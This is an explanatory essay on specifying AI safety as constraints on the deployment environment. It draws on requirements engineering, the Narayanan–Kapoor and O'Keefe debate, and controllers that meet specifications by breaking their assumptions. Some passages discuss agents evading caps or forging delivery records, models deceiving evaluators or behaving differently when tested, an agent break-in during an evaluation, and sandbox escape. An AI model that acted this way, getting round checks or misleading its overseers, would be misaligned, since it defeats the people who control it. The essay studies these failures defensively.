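# Specifying AI safety properties as constraints on the deployment environment rather than the model

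## What it means to place a safety requirement on the world

An AI agent is a trained model, usually a large language model, together with software that turns the model's outputs into actions such as sending an email, running a command or paying a bill. A safety requirement for an agent can apply to the model, for example that it should be honest, refuse to help with a break-in, or share its users' goals. A requirement can also apply to the deployment environment, meaning all the software, networks, devices, organisations and people the model acts on or through. "No customer record leaves the company's network" is a requirement about the environment, because it does not depend on a model being involved and would make equal sense in an office staffed by clerks.

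Placing a safety requirement on the deployment environment is attractive because a spending limit on a bank account, for example, is easier to inspect than a model's inner workings. But something has to ensure that the requirement is met. If that depends on the model behaving well, the engineers are still placing a demand on the model, and it is harder to notice.

The vocabulary for describing requirements on the world comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system has to achieve. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed it together in the 1990s. Zave recalls that basic issues such as control puzzled them both at first, and she summarizes their framework by saying that, for requirements, the environment is the only thing that matters.

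### The lift and the turnstile

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguishes the machine, which is the computer that engineers program for the job, from the environment, which is the part of the world the machine interacts with and where people observe and judge its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. A requirement is a condition on the environment. For example, a customer can require that the lift come when somebody presses a button, without mentioning a computer.

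The machine and the environment interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. The machine controls some of these, such as the event of switching on the motor, and the environment controls others, such as the state of the sensor at floor 2 being on. When a passenger gives up and leaves, that event is private to the environment, and the machine has no direct access to it. The position and speed of the lift car are also private, which seems to be a problem because the requirement is about where the car goes.

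Known facts about the environment close the gap. Jackson lists four:

- If the motor comes on with its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next.
- The "up" sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it.
- If the motor goes off while it is raising the car, the car halts after a further 8 inches.

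So the machine sets the polarity, starts the motor, waits for the sensor at the right floor and cuts the power. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch short. The machine relies on the list instead of measuring the car's position. If the brakes wear and the car starts to coast 12 inches, the same program, running without a fault, leaves its passengers nearly four inches above the floor.

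Jackson writes the argument as

E, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, E is a set of assertions about the environment that hold whatever the machine does, S is a specification of what the machine does at the shared boundary, and ⊢ means "entails". Anyone who accepts E and S must be able to deduce R with no further knowledge of the environment. The statements differ in mood as well as content. R and S express wishes; E claims to report facts. And E has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running in it. Jackson warns that new systems change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are hard to predict, and a bad prediction leaves a false statement in E.

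*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives three rules for a specification S: it mentions only shared phenomena, it constrains only what the machine controls, and its conditions depend only on the past. The paper's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, whose owner requires that entries never exceed payments. This requirement is not a specification, because the machine cannot directly detect entries or compel anyone to insert a coin. But the machine can lock and unlock the barrier. Visitors must push the barrier to enter, and they cannot push it while it is locked. The machine can therefore meet the requirement, without relying on visitors' honesty, by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins inserted.

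The zoo also wants everyone who has paid to get in. No machine can guarantee this, since a police cordon or the people ahead in the queue may stop a paying visitor. Jackson and Zave therefore require only that the machine itself not prevent entry. They needed some requirement like this because a turnstile that never unlocks satisfies the rule that nobody enters without paying.

Software alone cannot satisfy some requirements. Jackson imagines a customer who adds an unusual requirement that the lift cancel a passenger's request for a floor if the passenger leaves before reaching it. This is easy to formalise, but an ordinary lift sends its controller no signal that identifies who pressed a button or who walked out, so the controller cannot connect the request with the departure. Meeting the requirement means changing the lift, which Jackson calls environment engineering and places outside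 software development proper. Elsewhere he was more willing to include it. *Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter on products with machine-learned components, quotes him as saying that many development problems need "not just engineering in the world, but also engineering of the world".

The same chapter describes a crash in which E failed and everything else worked. The software on Lufthansa Flight 2904 had to block the thrust reversers while the plane was in the air. It treated the plane as on the ground if at least 6.3 tons rested on each landing gear or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. At Warsaw in 1993, the plane landed in rain and strong wind. The wheels aquaplaned and one landing gear carried too little weight, so neither condition held for several seconds. The pilot could not engage the reversers in time, and the plane overran the runway. The code matched its specification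 exactly. According to the chapter, wrong assumptions are a more pressing problem in discussions of safety than wrong code, although engineers spend most of their effort on the code.

### Which side of the line the model stands on

Jackson's engineers build the machine and take the environment as given. A trained model fits neither category well. Its developers build it, but they cannot write down the specification S and refine it step by step into a program, as they could for the lift.

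One option is to count the model as part of the machine. S is then a demand on the model, and it is hard to know whether the model meets it. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that whether ordinary code implements its specification is a logical question, but whether a machine that has learned from data about the world does so is an empirical one. His example is a system that picks out photographs containing stop signs. Given 1,000 images, 200 of which contain signs, it returns 400, of which 190 are correct. It has found 95% of the images with signs, but more than half of what it returned is wrong. That may be acceptable for gathering training pictures that a person will check afterwards, but it is dangerous in a car that brakes at every false alarm. In both uses, R can follow logically from E and S, but S is a premise estimated from a sample.

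The other option is to treat the model as part of the environment. Jackson, who was not writing about AI, says the line between machine and environment depends on what one is building. For the developers of an operating system kernel, the programs that run on the computer belong to the environment. Engineers can likewise treat the software around a model as the machine. The most important part of that software is a gate, which allows, blocks or replaces an action before it takes effect. The model then has the same role as the visitor in the zoo example, and S constrains only ordinary code.

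Placing a safety requirement on the world still leaves assumptions about the model, but it moves them into E, where a reader can find them and ask whether the argument needs them. It also makes it tempting to write "the model does not pass on passwords" as a fact when it may only be a hope. Jackson notes that people, devices and programs all have some properties that are given and others that somebody merely wants them to have, and he asks engineers to keep the two apart. Doing so matters more with a trained model than it did with a lift motor, whose maker could at least supply figures.

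Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, applies Jackson's scheme to language-model agents and claims that careful design of the interface and of the domain knowledge can satisfy requirements even if the machine is "an uncontrollable black box". The construction doesn't support so strong a claim, because the model itself produces the specification for each step from a vague request and the company's rules and manuals. The specification, S, is therefore an output of the black box, and the argument depends on the quality of that output. Park adds a check on the results of each action, feeds the outcome into the next round, and describes the process as converging on the requirement. Because the check happens after the action, it can catch a wrong hotel booking but comes too late for a payment that can't be reversed.

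### Three things "constraining the environment" can mean

A hypothetical company that uses an agent to buy office supplies could constrain the environment by stating a requirement about the world, limiting the agent's actions, or changing the world in which the agent acts. Writers on AI safety can mean any of these, and the three approaches provide very different guarantees.

A requirement on the world might be that the company never loses more than $5,000 a day through the agent's purchases. This defines failure but does not yet prevent it. Even defining failure takes work, because each term must refer to something people can recognise reliably. Jackson warns of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed an open valve as shut because the indicator reflected the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. People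 can reliably recognise "dollars leaving this account", but "harm" is much harder. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls it a vague predicate, with cases where people dispute whether anyone has been harmed.

Limiting actions means restricting what the model can send. The company could give its agent a single function that orders from ten approved suppliers, and no access to email or to the bank's website. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (Peng, 2026) provides some evidence that such limits work. It treats an agent's calls to a program's application programming interface (API, the channel through which other programs use it) as shared phenomena in Jackson's sense. On ten locally installed systems, agents restricted to APIs completed 56 of 58 tasks whose functions the API exposed, and none of the tasks whose functions it did not expose. The tasks were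 everyday ones, and Peng's aim is to get software makers to expose more functions, so the result is little evidence about an agent that is searching for a way around the limit. Peng also points out that many agents can now work an ordinary screen from screenshots, clicking as a person would, so a missing API function may slow them down but does not stop them. A limit on actions holds only if every effect the model can have passes through the limited channel, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation.

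Altering the world changes what an agent's action leads to once the agent has taken it. The company could open a separate account for supplies, top it up to $5,000 each morning and arrange with the bank that it can never be overdrawn. Even if the agent has the account's password, falls for a fraudulent invoice or tries to empty the account, the account pays out no more than $5,000 that day. This is Jackson's environment engineering. It often makes harm smaller or harder to cause without making it impossible. For example, requiring a second signature on large orders stops many bad purchases, but not those that fool both signatories.

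### Two uses of the word "specification"

Jackson's specification is a premise of the argument, whereas the specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is its conclusion. The paper defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches that give a system a quantitative guarantee, using a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects the world), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. The paper includes a world model because without one a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, and people usually care about relations between inputs and outcomes.

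Jackson's specification, S, deliberately covers only the machine's inputs and outputs, so that programmers can write a lift controller from it without knowing anything about lifts. The guaranteed-safe specification describes outcomes in the world, which makes it much closer to Jackson's requirement, R.

| What the statement describes | Jackson | *Gathering Requirements* | Dalrymple and colleagues |
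|---|---|---|---|
| The condition people want in the world | requirement (R) | system requirement | safety specification |
| What the argument takes as true of the world | environment assertion (E) | assumption | world model |
| What the built component does at its boundary | specification (S) | specification | no separate term; the verifier checks the AI system or its output |

A claim that a system provably meets its specification may be about signals at an interface, which is Jackson's sense, or about effects on the world. The Lufthansa software would have met its specification in Jackson's sense. A claim about effects on the world is only as reliable as the world model it relies on. Calling Jackson's S an "interface specification" distinguishes the two senses.

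### How much must one assume about the model?

With the model on the environment's side of the line, the safety argument for an agent has three kinds of premise:

E, G, M ⊢ R

E contains the environment assumptions, with every statement about the model removed. G describes what the gate and the other external checks do. M contains the assumptions about the model's own behaviour that the argument still needs. The residual obligation for R is the weakest M that makes the deduction valid.

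For the cap on daily losses, M can be empty, meaning that the company assumes nothing about the model. E is the assumption that the bank enforces the account limit and that the agent has no other way to commit the company's money, and R then follows for any sequence of outputs the model might produce. (One could fairly doubt E, since the agent might be able to open a credit line elsewhere.) If the requirement is instead "the agent buys only what the office needs", the capped account and approved suppliers are not enough, because an agent can comply with both while ordering forty staplers a day. To guarantee this R, the company must assume that the model judges need correctly, or add a check that does so and make assumptions about the check. In the extreme case, M just repeats R, as in "the model never buys anything unneeded", and the constraints on the environment contribute nothing to the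 guarantee.

Most requirements people have fall between the case where M is empty and the case where M repeats R. The question for each is what is the weakest statement M about the model's behaviour that implies R, given E and G, and what reason there is to believe it.

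## Arguments over whether safety belongs to the model or to its setting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, want defences in the environment to do most of the work. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) they argue that a question about safety has little meaning until somebody says who will use the model, and where. They write mainly about misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Their argument has four premises:

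1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model lacks that information, and a person who intends harm can withhold it.
3. A model that decides from the request alone must therefore refuse many harmless requests or help with some harmful ones.
4. Defenders at the places where attackers use the outputs have information that the model lacks.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. They state the first three premises outright and mostly imply the fourth through their examples.

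Phishing best fits the argument that safety belongs to the setting. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment. The wording is ordinary office prose, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes phishing emails is to have it refuse to write any emails. The employer's mail scanner can examine the attachment and check any link against a list of malicious sites, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

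The fourth premise is weaker for disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards. As a defence, they suggest detecting and labelling bot accounts, which hampers automated distribution but does nothing to stop real people from passing on a misleading message.

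The essay first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception, a kind of content that a model can refuse to make. After a reader objected, the essay was corrected to say that a model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. The correction added that refusing to generate any nudes is still worthwhile for many developers, but refusing to write any emails is not. A safety measure inside the model is therefore possible even when the model lacks context, but it also blocks every harmless request of the same kind, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the developer needs to serve those requests.

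The same calculation applies to bioweapons. The essay argues that information on pathogens is already on the internet, that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result, and that a model could avoid helping only by refusing all bioengineering questions. Its judgement of how much a model's help adds was about the models of early 2024. If that help became valuable enough to an attacker, refusing many biology questions could be worthwhile.

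Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for some content that is objectionable however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. Even in these cases, a filter outside the model could also inspect the content.

They make three further recommendations:

- People should assess a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. By this measure they found that openly released models add little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a substantial amount for non-consensual intimate images.
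- Red teams, the experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of what attackers can now do. Whether somebody can misuse the model is not worth asking, since the answer is always yes.
- Outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that built a powerful hacking tool from its own model would have to admit to releasing something it could not make safe.

### Could the model have the context after all?

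One objection to the argument is that the model could be given the missing information. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model with wide access to users' personal data would violate the principle of least privilege, by which each component gets only the access its task requires. It would also give thieves a new way to reach the data. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a narrower approach, in which the provider verifies who a user is or where they work, and the system uses that fact to decide whether the model may answer. Faking an affiliation with a laboratory would be harder for an attacker than typing a false story into a prompt. Verification therefore supplies some of the missing information, though a verified biologist with bad intentions would still get through. It also moves the decisive check from the model to the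 provider's procedures for admitting users, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

The 2025 essay also extends the argument to chains of requests. An attacker might have a model scan social media profiles, pick targets, write personal messages and then use the passwords obtained to exploit accounts. The authors say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself and that the harmful combination exists only in the attacker's own code. That is plausible for reading public profiles and writing a persuasive email, but hard to accept for the last task, since a model could often recognise from the request alone that it was being asked to break into other people's accounts.

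### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to the 2024 essay in May of that year with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepts a number of the essay's points but rejects its blanket claim. He argues that whether safety is a model property depends on where in the deployment cycle the best intervention lies, which is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or the deployment context.

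The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether a car is safe at 60 miles an hour depends on the road, but better brakes are still worth fitting. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that harm depends on context, and few would dispute it. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which gives the example that a robot spilling water matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. That doesn't make work on the model useless, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim it does. In 2025 they credited alignment training with reducing biased outputs and hindering casual attackers.

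Applying O'Keefe's criterion to a case requires saying what makes an intervention best. Two considerations follow from the argument about misuse. Whoever intervenes needs enough information to tell harmful use from harmless use, which favours the mail server for phishing emails and may favour the model for a request to use stolen passwords. The attacker must also be unable to remove the safeguard, which counts against any safeguard inside a model that attackers can download and retrain.

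### Assessing a model before anyone knows its use

The same dispute arises over when to assess safety. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call an assessment "downstream" if it examines a system in its context of use, and "upstream" if it examines a general model's capabilities apart from any application. (Narayanan and Kapoor use "downstream" differently, for defences placed where attackers use a model's outputs.)

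Downstream assessment is traditional safety engineering. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, trace it to causes such as a sticking valve, and add controls. Which controls matter depends on the context. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people, who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

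Upstream assessment looks for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, sets thresholds for capabilities such as carrying out cyberattacks and acquiring resources to run more copies of itself. McDermid and colleagues object that these capabilities are not yet hazards. A model might use extra copies of itself to cause harm, search for signs of cancer or draw cats. They add that safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, have succeeded in tens of percent of attempts. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used, which upstream frameworks largely leave out.

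McDermid and colleagues think AI developers and safety engineers can learn from each other. AI developers could learn to look for common-mode failures, in which several components fail in the same way at the same time. If one model checks another and both learned from the same data, they may make the same mistake, and the check adds less protection than it appears to. Safety engineers could use what AI researchers know about how general models fail. Models often do badly, for example, when the world differs from their training data. For a self-driving car, the specific question is whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause an unsafe manoeuvre. McDermid and colleagues consider it an open research problem to work out systematically which specific hazards follow from such general weaknesses.

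### The objection from general-purpose use

If a model can draft contracts, write software and advise patients, it has no single deployment environment to constrain. Car makers have met a smaller version of this problem, because an automotive standard allows engineers to analyse a component "out of context", without knowing which vehicle will contain it. One safety adviser worked on an electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, only the rear wheels, or the rear axle together with each front wheel. In the adviser's experience, covering all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design. Nobody can list every environment in which a language model might be deployed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that developers discover such a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand.

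The best reply is to attach requirements to each deployment. A company can cap the account its purchasing agent uses without knowing what the same model does in a hospital, and the hospital can set its own limits. *A Structured Approach* also supports this approach, arguing that prompts, tools and retrieved documents shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the surrounding system.

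Some experimental evidence supports this. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared models on multiple-choice radiology questions under several conditions, including one with no reference material and one with clean evidence. The condition accounted for more of the variation in high-risk errors than the model family did. The clean evidence is an unrealistic best case, because its writers knew the correct answers. The conditions changed what the models were given, so the result supports assessing models in context but is not evidence that outside limits can contain them.

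Requirements on each deployment also work only if the deployer is willing to adopt them. A phisher will not put safeguards around his own model, so the constraint has to sit in somebody else's environment, such as the victim's mail server or, for a pathogen, the company that receives an order for synthetic DNA. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for this approach, which they call resilience, over restrictions on who may have capable models. They argue that such restrictions rely on a single chokepoint and gain at most a few months before similar capabilities become widely available. But they concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended, that attackers can use a new capability without waiting for slow institutions to adopt it, and that the US government has so far done little about resilience. Downstream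 defences therefore often cannot yet be relied on to stop an attack.

A second gap appears when many deployments fail together. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport were affected in the same way at once. A shipping regulator can require a safe voyage planner but has no authority over the railways. McDermid and colleagues propose that industry regulators handle specific applications, while national AI regulators watch for risks that cross industries and for direct uses of general models, such as influencing an election.

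### The objection from harm before release

Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that policies fail for advanced AI when they have developers build a system, evaluate it and release it if it passes. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road, but a capable model might do harm while its developers are still testing it, by exploiting a hardware flaw, reaching the internet or persuading a staff member to help.

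He adds that the evaluation may mislead. In one of his examples, the researcher Charles Ofria was simulating evolving organisms and wanted to remove mutations that made them reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated the fast ones. Reproduction rates in the main simulation rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop reproducing there.

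The reply is that a test rig or a training cluster is also an environment, so developers can place requirements on it from the start. "Nothing in this test sends traffic outside the laboratory's network" is a requirement on the environment, just as a spending cap is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, which confirmed Korzekwa's warning about harm before release. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor maintain, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in.

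Developers have to describe a deployment environment before they can constrain it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not fully specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. It was also unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools and guardrails.

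Part of Korzekwa's objection still holds. Developers test a model to find out what it can do, so they have to build the test environment before they know. If they justify that environment partly by claiming that the model cannot find a flaw in the network's defences, they assume a result that the test was meant to provide.

### When the model itself acts against its instructions

The 2024 essay claimed only that its argument applied "less strongly" to failures other than misuse. A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor went further and wrote that "the primary defense against misalignment, again, lies downstream". Misalignment here means that a system acts against the intent of its developer or user. They argue that secure infrastructure resists intruders whether they are criminals or models. They add that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well in smaller ones,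 and that a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never reach that stage.

The premise about missing context does not apply to a model that leaves its test environment against explicit instructions. Such a model has the relevant facts and may know that it should not leave. Training could in principle correct the fault directly, so O'Keefe's criterion will favour work on the model more often than it does for misuse. The case for outside defences therefore has to rest on the difficulty of knowing whether the training worked. That difficulty also weakens the argument from gradual promotion, which assumes that good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones. Ofria's organisms, for example, behaved well whenever he measured them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a model might deceive its evaluators, but they treat this as an engineering problem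 that developers can work on before and during deployment.

In another respect, constraints on the environment suit misaligned models better than misuse. The company running the model wants the constraints and owns the network, accounts and passwords, so it can check the model's actions before they take effect. A phisher's victims have no such power over the phisher's model. But an agent working inside a company already has access that an outside attacker would have to steal, and scanning incoming mail will not stop it. The threat of prosecution may deter a person but gives no assurance about a model, although it can make the model's owner more careful. In their 2026 essay on loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

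The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the claim that control is sufficient without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 position is more guarded than that claim. They say that alignment alone is not enough and that controlling agents is not a solved problem, but they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities if companies and governments invest in it. Whether it can keep pace depends on the constraint. A bank's daily limit on an account does not weaken as models improve, provided the bank's systems stay secure, but a sandbox with undiscovered flaws does, because a more capable model can find more of them.

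## How assumptions about the world can turn back into demands on the model

A bank's daily limit on an account stops protecting the company once the agent can open a second account, even though the bank still enforces the limit as promised. The protection relied on an unstated assumption that the company has only one account, which the agent can make false with an action it is permitted to take.

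An assumption about the environment may be true only if the model behaves in certain ways, even if the assumption does not mention the model. The safety argument must then also assume that the model will behave in those ways, so part of the constraint on the environment becomes a demand on the model.

### A purchasing agent with a daily cap

The following example is invented, as an illustration. A company lets an agent pay suppliers through a single payment function. A gate outside the model refuses any payment above £500 and every payment after the twentieth in a day. If the agent makes k payments in a day, of p₁ to pₖ pounds, then k is at most 20 and each payment is at most £500, so

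daily loss ≤ p₁ + … + pₖ ≤ 20 × £500 = £10,000.

This calculation does not depend on the model's behaviour, so M, the set of assumptions about that behaviour, is empty, as it was for the capped account. E must still include the assumptions that the agent can commit the company's money only through the payment function and cannot alter the gate's count of payments. The bound also limits only daily losses. Losing £10,000 a day adds up to £2.5 million over 250 working days, so limiting yearly losses requires either a yearly cap or somebody who notices the losses and stops them.

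Suppose the company wants a separate account for each department, and the gate applies its cap to each account. With n accounts, the bound becomes n × £10,000 a day. If the finance office opens three accounts and nobody else can open any, the company can lose at most £30,000 a day and M is still empty. If the agent can open accounts, n depends on the model, and there is no bound until somebody adds a premise such as "the agent opens no more than three accounts", which is a residual obligation. The company can remove that obligation by withholding the function that opens accounts, or by having the gate count payments across all accounts. The problem is easy to miss because every payment obeys the rules.

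A different requirement is harder to repair: the company should pay only for goods delivered. The gate cannot see the loading bay, so it checks a delivery record before it releases a payment. The argument has two steps:

- If the company pays, a delivery record exists. (The gate ensures this.)
- If a delivery record exists, the goods arrived. (This is an environment assumption.)

When a scanner in the warehouse writes the records and the agent can only read them, the second step depends on the scanner and the warehouse staff. If the agent can write the records itself, the step depends on the agent to record deliveries truthfully. This is again a residual obligation, about as hard to establish as the original requirement, because an agent that would pay for missing goods might also record that they came. The gate still stops careless payments, and a dishonest payment leaves a false record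 that an auditor may find, but the gate no longer guarantees the requirement.

An engineer who removes from E only the statements that mention the model will leave in "Every delivery record is true." A better test is whether any sequence of actions available to the model could make a statement in E false. E has to be true whichever sequence the model chooses, including ones the engineers do not expect. If a sequence would make E false, the engineers have to block it or add to M the premise that the model will not choose it. The test is only as reliable as their knowledge of what the model's actions can do, and errors in that knowledge are a separate problem.

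Jackson's rule that E must describe the world with the machine running in it matters even more when the machine is an AI agent. A new lift changes people's habits over months, as a side effect, but an agent can change the facts in E within seconds, and may do so because the change helps it finish its task.

### Controllers that succeed by breaking the assumption

Computer scientists have studied this problem in reactive synthesis, which builds a controller automatically from a specification. The controller is "reactive" because it keeps exchanging signals with its environment instead of computing one answer and stopping. Engineers typically supply an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee B that they want, and a tool searches for a controller that satisfies

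A → B

A controller must satisfy the specification "if A, then B" however the environment behaves, where A is an assumption about the environment and B is the required guarantee. This implication is false only when A is true and B is false, so the controller can satisfy it by either ensuring B or making A false.

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises the club's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard at winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

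They also give a small formal example, in which a controller receives requests and issues grants. The guarantee B is that the controller grants each request at the next time step. The assumption A is that the environment never permanently stops sending requests, and that after sending one it waits for a grant before sending another. A controller that never grants anything satisfies A → B, because it makes A impossible to satisfy. After its first request, the environment violates A if it sends another without receiving a grant, and also if it never sends another. A is false either way, so the implication is true, even though the controller ignored the only request that A allowed.

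Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners of a maze with three columns and two rows. (GR(1) is a restricted class of specifications for which synthesis is comparatively fast.) The specification assumes that a second robot in the maze keeps returning to the other two corners. Walls leave the middle column as the only passage between the rows, so each robot sometimes has to wait for the other to clear it. Without the assumption, the second robot could stay in the passage forever, and no strategy could guarantee that the first robot keeps reaching both its corners.

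For this problem, a standard tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has left its lower corner, then moves into that corner and stays there. The second robot can then never return to the corner, so the assumption is false and the first robot meets its specification without finishing its rounds. If the second robot is slow to set off, the first parks in the passage instead. Majumdar and colleagues also tried larger mazes. On every one where the robot could break the assumption, the standard algorithm returned a strategy that did so.

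*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) points out that such a strategy is also bad for the agent. An agent that makes its assumption false loses its model of the world and may not have reached its goal.

These results show that a system can break an assumption without a hostile motive. Searching for any way to meet a stated condition is enough, if breaking the assumption is one of the ways. For example, an agent told to clear every invoice that has a matching delivery record could finish early by writing the records itself. But developers don't give a language model a formula to satisfy, as they do a synthesised controller, and the results don't measure how often a trained model would break an assumption.

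### Three repairs and their costs

One repair is to accept only assumptions that the controller cannot break. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start from specifications that no controller can meet and compute an assumption that would make each one achievable. In their simplest example, a controller has to keep a signal called "out" on until the environment sends a signal called "in", which it may never do. Assuming that "in" arrives eventually solves the problem. Formally, so does assuming that "out" comes on eventually, because the controller can make that assumption false by keeping "out" off forever. To rule this out, Chatterjee and colleagues require that some environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. This is close to Jackson's condition that E hold whatever the machine does, but a little weaker,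 because it shows only that some environment could satisfy the assumption, and engineers still have to find out whether theirs will.

This repair makes assumptions harder to choose. In a simplified version of a real hardware specification, the controller must eventually grant every request but must not issue a grant just after a "cancel" signal. This is impossible if the environment cancels forever. Assuming nobody ever cancels would remove the problem, but a controller built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. A better assumption is that, after a request, the environment eventually stops cancelling for a moment unless the controller has already issued a grant.

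Engineers would like the weakest assumption that works, but Chatterjee and colleagues show that there may be no single weakest one. Suppose a controller can succeed by holding "out" on until one input arrives, or off until another does. Assuming that the first input will arrive is enough, and so is assuming that the second will. The weaker assumption that at least one of them will arrive is not enough, because the controller must set "out" without information about which one it will be. The algorithm also uses fairness conditions, which say that if a certain move is available to the environment again and again, the environment makes that move again and again. Finding the smallest sufficient set of these conditions is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. The algorithm instead finds a set that stops being sufficient if any condition is removed.

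Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption unchanged and restrict the controller. Its strategy must ensure that, after every finite history, the environment still has some way to continue that satisfies the assumption. They call such a strategy non-conflicting. In the maze, the first robot then waits for the second to pass through, crosses after it, and does the same on the way back, so both keep visiting their corners.

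The restriction makes the algorithm slower and its controllers larger. In the worst case, the running time still grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the standard algorithm, but on the maze problems the new algorithm was about ten times slower. For a maze with 20 rows, it took 201 seconds instead of 21, and its strategy had 5,799 states instead of 64. This comparison favors the standard algorithm, whose strategies were small and quick to compute but all worked by blocking the other robot. In a modified maze where neither algorithm could break the assumption, the gap was smaller. The new algorithm took 163 seconds and produced a strategy with 6,000 states, while the standard one took 37 seconds and produced one with 3,926.

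Two limits matter more for safety than the computing time. A log of one run cannot show whether a controller is non-conflicting, because that depends on what the environment could still do at each point. The method also assumes that the environment is flexible enough to take any opportunity the controller leaves it. If the second robot had to return to its lower corner to recharge before going to the upper one, a non-conflicting strategy could still block it.

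A third approach asks what the controller should do once the assumption has failed. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When one plane too many arrives, A is false, and a controller that satisfies only A → B may stop serving any plane at all. A sensible system would respond a little more slowly, or turn away the extra plane. Bloem and colleagues therefore want a controller to do more than satisfy the implication. It should meet its guarantees as well as it can when the assumption fails, keep trying when the worst case would be hopeless, and help the environment keep the assumption where possible. They survey several ways of getting some of this:

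- A stricter reading of the implication makes the controller keep any promise whose breach would show at a definite moment, for at least as long as the environment keeps its own promises of that kind. This rules out the controller that never grants a request due at the next step. If the specification says only that grants must come "eventually", the same trick works again, because there is no moment at which the controller has yet broken its promise.
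- Robust synthesis requires that a small breach of the assumption cause only a small breach of the guarantee. Somebody must first define how to measure both, and existing methods optimise only for the worst case.
- Assume-guarantee synthesis designs the controller and its environment together, so that each works with any version of the other that keeps its own specification. The designers need a specification for both, and some pairs of components that could work together have no solution of this kind.

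None of the eleven approaches that Bloem and colleagues compared in 2014 met all their goals.

For a company with a purchasing agent, the important difference between the repairs is who has to carry them out. Engineers can apply the rule of Chatterjee and colleagues to E without knowing anything about the model. "The bank refuses the twenty-first payment" passes, but "the company has one account" fails if the agent can open another. Majumdar and colleagues' repair works because their tool builds the controller and can prove that it is non-conflicting. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, so "the agent never prevents the world from satisfying our assumptions" would be one more entry in M. Engineers can make the system fail gently through the gate, which is ordinary software. For example, if a weekly stock count doesn't match the delivery records, the gate could cut the daily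 cap to £1,000 until somebody finds out why, though this wouldn't undo losses from before the count.

### Approvers are part of the environment too

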